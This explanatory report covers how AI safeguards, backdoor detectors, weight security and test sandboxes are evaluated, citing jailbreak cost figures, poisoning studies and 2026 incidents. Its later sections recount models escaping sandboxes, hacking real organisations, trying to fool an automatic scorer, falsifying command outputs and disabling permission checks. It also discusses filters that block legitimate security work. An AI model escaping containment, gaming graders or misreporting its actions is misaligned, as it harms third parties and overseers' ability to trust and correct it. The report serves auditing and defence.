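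Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher on AISI's safeguards work, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. If a developer reported only the five-hour figure, it would be accurate but cover only a small part of the product. AISI suggests that areas with few harmless uses are easier to defend, which would make cybersecurity harder to defend because it has many harmless uses.

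More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting attacks. When AISI compared models' scores on a general test of ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

Attacks are also improving. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do some of the work of finding a jailbreak, the hours an expert needs to find one are a less reassuring measure of a system's safeguards.

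Nasr and colleagues give the best evidence that an easy test can mislead. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two of the defences, a standard set of fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who broke the defences in every scenario they faced, although the fixed attacks had failed in all of them.

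The study tested each defence alone and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so a commercial model with several layers of defence and staff who close suspicious accounts should be harder to break. But the easy and hard tests used the same defences, so the original scores mainly reflected how weak the attacks were.

In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four commercial models. The researchers built a toolkit that combines known attack techniques, then ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under the same conditions. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal attack.

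Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every area tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked for cyberattacks alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit they used would probably cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, adding real expertise produced about ten times as many successful attacks.

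GPT-5.6 Sol did less well in AISI's tests. Forkast reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks that kept working over long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. OpenAI may have repaired the safeguards between the two tests. Both results may well be right about the same version, too, because FAR.AI was recombining known techniques and deliberately held some attacks back. FAR.AI treats its Minimal Standard, the list of attacks a model should withstand, as a minimum. Failing it is strong evidence of poor safeguards, since other developers already defend against everything on the list, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to another low-effort attack because FAR.AI ran only a sample.

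### What a run without failures proves

The equation that gave a bound of about 1% for 300 clean attempts, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, has a handy shortcut. Its left side is the chance that a system with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent requests without failing. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

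*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which could mean 30,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a million requests would take about three million trials without a failure. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common errors in safety arguments. The formula gives a way to calculate how much evidence a run without failures provides.

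Even this modest bound holds only if the trials resemble later use. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary customers who get a harmful answer by accident, provided the testers sampled the requests fairly. But an attacker searches for a request that works and then reuses it. A jailbreak might succeed nearly every time it is used, yet be so rare among possible prompts that a million random trials would miss it. The failure rate therefore depends on the user as well as the model, so the same defence could let through 1% of one set of attacks and more than 95% of another.

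"Hours of expert effort" measures how much work this search takes. A result of seven hours means that one team, with its particular skills and access, took that long to find an attack. Another team might have taken two hours or twenty, so a single result is a rough guide. If a team finds nothing in 40 hours, the result supports the claim that teams with similar skills and access usually need longer, but no formula can convert it into a probability of failure.

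The measure also applies mainly to the first person to find an attack. Once that person publishes it, others can copy it in minutes, as the 10-minute result shows. A developer that relies on a figure of 40 hours therefore needs monitoring that detects a long series of attempts, and must fix known holes quickly. AISI argues for strong safeguards because they can delay low-effort misuse of a new capability while defenders prepare for it. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example safety case for connecting such results to a decision.

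### What strict safeguards cost

A model that refused everything would pass every jailbreak test, so a safeguard's score means little without the number of harmless requests it blocks. That number can be large even for an accurate filter, because attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 950 attacks and about 100,000 harmless requests, which is more than 100 harmless requests for each attack. Anthropic's policy accordingly notes that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

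OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors did. That result doesn't cover the filters and monitors around the model, which customers also have to get past. Before the launch, OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When that happens, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops for customers who call the model from their own software.

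Safeguards hinder security researchers the most, because their legitimate work looks like an attack. During the July break-in, safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation. Vetting helps, but approval may come too late for someone investigating a break-in. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, and says that high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Independent researchers cannot get Red Team Access, and a security firm needs separate approval before using its access for clients. Safeguards may still block allowed work by approved users.

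These drawbacks seem acceptable for the most dangerous capabilities, where one successful misuse could do great harm and a two-day wait usually does not. They are harder to justify for routine defensive work, especially if an attacker can get the same help from a weaker competitor for $58. Tiered access is a sensible compromise, though it favours established organisations over the individuals who find many of the flaws.

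The policies also restrict who may test the safeguards. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking its models without prior authorisation, and OpenAI's list of banned uses includes "unsolicited safety testing". The companies have these rules because they can't reliably tell a researcher's attack from a criminal's. But the rules also give a developer a say in who tests its claims, and an outsider who finds a serious flaw without authorisation may lose their account.

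## Checking a model for tampering and hidden backdoors

A jailbreak test can miss a backdoor because the red team may never type the phrase that triggers it. Checking a model's integrity also requires examining its files, history and inner workings.

Tampering can happen at any stage, and each stage leaves different evidence.

| Where someone could tamper | What could happen | What a checker can inspect |
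|---|---|---|
| Training data | An outsider plants documents that teach the model a trigger | Lists of sources, filtering records, samples of the text |
| Training code | An insider changes what the training rewards or how it picks random numbers | The history of the code, approvals, library versions |
| Fine-tuning | A contractor supplies poisoned examples | The examples, and the weights before and after |
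| Downloaded base model | The developer builds on a model that already has a backdoor | The publisher's signature and records, scans of the weights |
| Stored weights | An intruder edits or swaps the files | File fingerprints, signatures, access logs |
| Serving system | The provider runs a different model or changes its instructions | The files and settings on the server, comparisons of outputs |

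Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with code from tampering with weights. An attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model's files that runs when someone loads the model, and malware scanners are the first defence against this. Those scanners can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because it contains no malicious code.

### What a signature proves

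A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. Someone who has the correct hash can therefore detect any change to the stored weights, though not whether a thief has copied them. But an intruder who can replace a model on a download site may also be able to replace the hash published beside it.

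Digital signatures solve this problem. The publisher signs the model with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) promoted a common format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing, which NVIDIA uses in its model catalogue. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the whole bundle, so nobody can swap a configuration file undetected, even if they leave the weights alone.

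The checker recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and confirms who signed the model. The last step is easy to skip, but without it a user could accept a tampered model that a stranger had validly signed. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM address, because the format also accepts certificates that people issue to themselves.

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the key's holder signed them, but not that the model was clean when it was signed. If poisoned documents had entered the training data, the developer would sign the backdoored model in good faith and every customer's signature check would pass.

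An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. When someone discovers a poisoned dataset, developers can use these lists to find the models that used it. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, provide no cryptographic verification of what they list, according to a draft that Sharif submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Signing the list would prove who wrote it, but not that its entries are accurate.

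Sharif also notes that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. Customers of a closed model therefore have to either trust the provider about which model answered or compare outputs as *CertClaim* proposes.

### How little poison is enough

Developers train models on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

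Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure.

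The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Under the old assumption, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Spot checks would probably miss 250 poisoned documents. If all the documents were about equally long, the largest training set would hold some 155 million, and a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including even one of the 250. Filters that search all the text for suspicious patterns should do better, but Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data.

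Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These results don't show that anyone can backdoor a commercial model with 250 web pages. The models tested were small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. The study also did not test whether a backdoor learned from web text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

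### Searching for an unknown trigger

Work on detection usually starts from Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. Researchers planted backdoors in models, with triggers such as a "DEPLOYMENT" tag. Microsoft reports that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were more likely to persist in large models.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for backdoors, which relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner first prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and picks out phrases that might be triggers. It then inserts each phrase into ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input shape the next word) and makes the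 output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Because the sample of clean models is small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, by the same calculation as for failed jailbreaks.

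If an auditor put the chance that a model contains a backdoor at 1% before scanning, a clean scan would lower it to roughly 0.12%, but only if the backdoor resembles the 41 in the test. Microsoft reports that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct.

Triggers that consist of a topic or situation may also be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the scanner's premise that poisoned data leaks into a model's output, not the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers of this kind when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in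 more realistic settings.

Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of a fine-tuned suspect, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. All fine-tuning amplifies some tokens, so the method compares the scores with those of a few clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, that token was part of the real trigger. A version built for detection flagged none of six clean models.

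Khilar then attacked the method by adding a penalty during training for whatever it measures. This hid the trigger every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. Nasr and colleagues had already found the same weakness in jailbreak defences.

Larger models are also harder to check. Khilar cites the conclusion of TrojAI, a US research programme, that weight analysis works best on smaller models when there are clean models to compare them with, and works less well on large, complex ones. There is little evidence on very large models. The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion weights each, and zxsimon recalls in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that random prompting did not quite work.

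Customers who can only send prompts have even weaker tools. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models by feeding each answer back in as the next prompt. The loop found triggers in 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. In one model, neither method found any. The loop raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 iterations on clean models. A full test ran for 200 iterations, so if false alarms occurred evenly at that rate, about 29% of clean models would produce at least one.

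Some detectors work only when the backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which separated imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly in controlled sleeper-agent models. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested a detector for backdoors built into a model's structure. In an image-retrieval task, it caught 92.4% of manipulated inputs but flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On a second task it caught all 500 triggered prompts with a 2.6% false-alarm rate, but the researchers had calibrated it against the attacks they tested. Such detectors are useful for monitoring after release, but they cannot clear a model beforehand because testers may never trigger the backdoor.

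### Backdoors that no test can find

Better research might fix the weaknesses of these detectors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat every practical detector if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

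Suppose first that the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, which researchers call black-box access. The company can add a component that overrides the decision whenever the application's details contain a valid hidden digital signature. The bank cannot forge a signature without the private key, so it cannot find even one application for which the clean and backdoored classifiers give different decisions. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. If the bank could see the weights, it might notice the extra component, because the company has not hidden it.

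White-box access gives the bank all the weights and the training data. Here Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability for simple networks with one layer of random numbers, including a type called Random Fourier Features. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. For every efficient test *D*, which outputs 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored,

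|Pr[*D*(clean) = 1] − Pr[*D*(backdoored) = 1]| is negligible.

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "negligible" means too small to be of practical use. A test that flagged 90% of these backdoored models would therefore also flag about 90% of clean ones.

For Random Fourier Features, the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. Take a list of random numbers *y*, a secret direction *s* and a little noise *e*, and compute

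*z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1),

where ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ measures how far *y* points along *s*, γ is a fixed scaling factor, and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. Anyone who knows *s* can see the regular pattern linking *y* and *z*. To everyone else, the pairs look like pure noise, unless they can solve the lattice problems on which much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies. The company hides such a pattern in the network's random numbers, and adding its key to an application then reverses the decision.

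It is less clear how far this extends to large language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proofs cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts their weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the key in the Random Fourier Features construction gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

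Their own construction avoids that flaw and covers a class of deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. A detector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. But the backdoor is of a different kind, which lets the trainer find different inputs that produce almost the same output. Other researchers have extended the theory to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too inefficient for practical use.

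The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains the model. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can only add examples to the training data has less power. If training can teach a model to recognise triggers from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The defender still has to obtain the labelled examples, and the proof covers only attackers who influence training through the labels.

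The theorem limits what inspecting a finished model can achieve, but it does not rule out controls on how the model is made. The white-box constructions require the company to choose the random numbers, so the bank could supply them instead, or several independent servers could generate them jointly. The company would then have to prove that it had used those numbers, the agreed data and the agreed method. Cryptographic proofs of this kind exist in principle, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing one takes considerably more work than the training. The approach is also better suited to a company that only supplies computing power than to an AI developer, which chooses its own data and methods.

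### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how one might remove a backdoor without detecting it, comparing this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see.

Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y* safely, a user can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then use it again to add the two results. Even if *x* + *y* is one of the corrupted inputs, this method gives the program different inputs. All three results are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes errors rare.

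Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work without access to a model's weights if the true answers follow certain simple patterns, such as a linear formula or a shallow decision tree. But it is hard to see how to split a request like "write a secure login page" into random questions whose answers add up to the right one.

Practical methods for language models retrain the suspect model instead. *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting the success rate of planted triggers from 95–99% to under 1% without knowing what the triggers were, while largely preserving text quality. This result is more encouraging than that of *Sleeper Agents*, but the researchers could measure it only because they had planted the triggers. An auditor who retrains a model to remove an unknown backdoor cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed that a malicious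 trainer can rewrite any network so that standard retraining leaves it unchanged.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs controlled, logged training as well as tests of the finished model. Before training, the developer should record hashes of the data and code, and an outside party should supply the random numbers or help generate them. During training, the developer should log every change, save the weights regularly, and keep the logs and saved weights in storage that the training staff cannot edit.

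The auditor can then choose a stretch of training at random, rerun it from one saved copy of the model and compare the result with the next saved copy. Different hardware produces slightly different numbers, so the comparison has to allow a margin, in which an attacker might hide small changes. When training ends, the developer signs the weights, and the signature and these records together tie the released model to a documented process.

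An auditor cannot tell from logs whether the data was harmless, because a poisoned document is logged the same way as a clean one. Logs also would not reveal a hidden objective that arose in training without an attacker. The auditor should therefore ask for the weights, the base model and some clean fine-tuned versions for comparison (Khilar found that five were enough), and run several kinds of scanner. The auditor's report should state which types of backdoor each scanner can find and the largest model anyone has tested it on. After release, the developer should check the hashes of the files on its servers and monitor the model for signs of a trigger.

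A company that builds on a downloaded model often cannot get the training records. Without them, an auditor can conclude only that the scanners found no backdoor of the types they cover. For a model that will handle payments or run commands on a company's network, that is weak evidence, so the company should restrict what the model can do without a person's approval.

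## Checking the protection of weights and the containment of tests

Signatures and logs do not stop a thief from copying a model's weights. The jobs of a developer's security staff include guarding the weights and keeping a model undergoing a dangerous test away from everyone else's computers. Blocking a server's outgoing traffic helps with both, because it makes it harder for a thief to remove weights and for a model to reach the internet.

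### RAND's levels and where developers stand

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The report describes 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report.

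Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, as a speaker explains in *Security*, a talk on data centres published by FAR.AI. Level 4 covers routine operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of the requirements for level 5, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. It defines level 5 only as security that "could plausibly thwart" them.

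The Financial Times report of December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Anthropic's own account fits that estimate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's report, says the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers using new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the bar of stopping those attackers. Since level 3 includes insiders, a company that excludes the sophisticated ones probably falls a little short of it. But Anthropic was describing what it designed its defences to do, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of the report.

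Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version has redactions, so outsiders may struggle to check how many are complete. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype, mostly to measure how much isolation slows people's work, but had not put as much effort into physical security.

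Even if the weights were perfectly protected, someone could still steal the algorithmic insights, or know-how, behind a model. RAND has since extended its security levels to these insights, which are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

### What an assessor does

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access, limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware security keys. It redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six, so an assessor should start by asking for the full text.

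To check the two-person rule, the assessor needs a list of every account, human or automated, that can read the weights, and a reason for each. Comparing the list with staff records may reveal accounts belonging to people who have left. The assessor can then check a sample of the occasions when someone opened the weights for two approvals each. The sample should come from the storage system's logs, because the approval system's records cover only people who followed the rule. The assessor can also log in as an ordinary engineer and try to open the weights alone.

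A limit on the rate of outgoing data slows the theft of model weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes per second (invented figures), a thief would need about 56 hours to copy them, so the limit works only if someone notices sooner. An assessor can test this by sending out dummy data at that rate and timing the response.

Hired attackers can test the defences in combination, first from outside and then from an employee's laptop, since a real intruder will probably get hold of one eventually. If they can't break in after a few weeks, that is little evidence that a state agency with years to try would also fail.

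Interviews can uncover exceptions that nobody wrote down, such as engineers moving a model while the approval system was broken. For insider risk, the assessor should examine staff vetting and ask whether anyone who can reach the weights can also switch off the logs.

Missing logs have hidden failures at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off the filters for biological misuse on contractors' traffic and stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. In another case, an employee's unmonitored agent started further agents with their permission checks off, and people found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. An assessor who read only the alerts would have seen nothing wrong in either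 case.

Protecting the weights also doesn't stop someone from using a model without permission. In April 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating such access through a supplier. The Risk Report seems to describe the same episode, in which contractors exploited a flaw in a supplier's platform to get an access key and could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but never accessed the weights.

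### What a certificate adds

Companies often answer questions about security with a certificate. The best-known ones predate concern about stolen weights, and newer guidance deals with AI directly.

| Standard | What the company can show | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An outside certifier found that the company manages its security risks systematically, within a scope the company chose | Whether the scope includes the computers that hold the weights, and which attackers the controls would stop |
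| SOC 2 | An accounting firm examined the controls the company described, on one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2) | Systems and threats outside that description |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The company meets baseline security requirements for AI systems, covering threats such as poisoned data | Whether the defences would hold against attackers well above the baseline |
| Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute | The company follows recommended practices, which include protecting weights | Whether it follows them well, since NIST issues no certificate |

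A certificate can still reduce an assessor's work, because certifiers check routine matters such as whether former staff lose their access. But none of these standards grades a company by the kind of attacker it could stop, as RAND does. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope statement or system description and check whether it names the training clusters and model storage.

### How models under test reached real systems

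Developers test a model's hacking ability with some safeguards switched off to learn what it can do without them. Safety then depends on the sandbox, the isolated set of computers where the test runs. In 2026, models broke out of a closed sandbox at OpenAI, found a sandbox that was open by mistake at a company testing for Anthropic, and misused internet access that UK AISI had deliberately given them.

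OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company's test machines had no direct internet access but could use a shared internal service that supplied software. The models got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. OpenAI also blames impossible tasks in the test, the models' persistence, and messages between agents that drew others away from their assignments. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

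OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service. They rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on 6 July, but one succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, and within days agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had good evidence that it had fixed the known flaws, but it lacked good evidence that the sandbox was closed.

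After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment run by Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Irregular's chief executive had helped write RAND's report on protecting weights, so a lack of security expertise is an unlikely explanation.

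Reading transcripts is a poor way to find an open internet connection. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitor sampled 0.2% of the type of traffic in which the incidents behind the company's higher risk rating occurred. If it had picked whole runs at random at that rate, it would have had about a 1.2% chance of picking at least one of the six runs involved (1 − 0.998⁶). A tester who tried to open an outside web page from the test machine before starting would probably have found the problem at once. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

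Anthropic revised its explanation as it learned more. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been attacking what their instructions described as a simulation. But Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed the incidents to recklessness and motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it is on the real internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

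Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

UK AISI disclosed its own incident on 4 August. It had run one challenge 122 times in late July, using several models with reduced safeguards and live internet access. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. About 8% of AISI's runs included unauthorised actions, compared with about 0.004% of those Anthropic reviewed. The gap doesn't show that AISI was less careful, because AISI repeated a single challenge with the internet open by design, while Anthropic was counting break-ins across a large archive of different tests.

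### New rules for containment

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It restarted internal tests and then external ones, after asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should confirm that the challenge has a solution, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it. A monitor should follow each run live and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

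Testers should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the second statement is false, and the model has a reason to treat every system it reaches as part of the simulation. The first instruction still applies in that case.

Before the real test, the model should try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. This check is sensible, but by the rule of three, 1,000 independent attempts without an escape would still be consistent with a rate of about 60 escapes in 20,000 runs. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

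OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. Monitors read the models' written reasoning and alert staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI developed the expanded system knowing what had happened. The September escape that led OpenAI to halt training came less than four weeks after it published these plans.

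### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report spending six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

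With their access, the investigators found details that OpenAI's first disclosure lacked. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and some 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the models' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Early accounts had said the models were trying to get the test's answers.

They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified the output of some commands. The cases they saw were small trials, and they found no sign that agents had altered the original source of the transcripts. Still, an investigator who relies on transcripts should compare them with network logs stored where the model cannot reach them.

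OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs among the subjects left out. The investigation therefore offers no independent assurance that the new sandboxes work.

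OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit worrying that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* calls for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned fixes address them, which could take weeks or months.

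### How realistic a test should be

A sealed test can underestimate a model because real attackers look things up, download tools and exploit services that testers may not think to reproduce. AISI's open test showed what models would do to real organisations given the chance, but it exposed those organisations to the danger that testing is meant to prevent.

Much of the trouble in 2026 had little to do with realism, though. A connection left open by mistake made Irregular's tests more dangerous, and OpenAI unintentionally set impossible tasks. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the agents access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some work needed software packages or web access, but testers could often copy the required packages into the sandbox beforehand.

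Developers can also contain a test by simulating the systems a model acts on. In August, Anthropic described tests in which a second model generated a simulated response to every action, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. Such a test can reveal dangerous conduct safely, but a convincing simulation is hard to build, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

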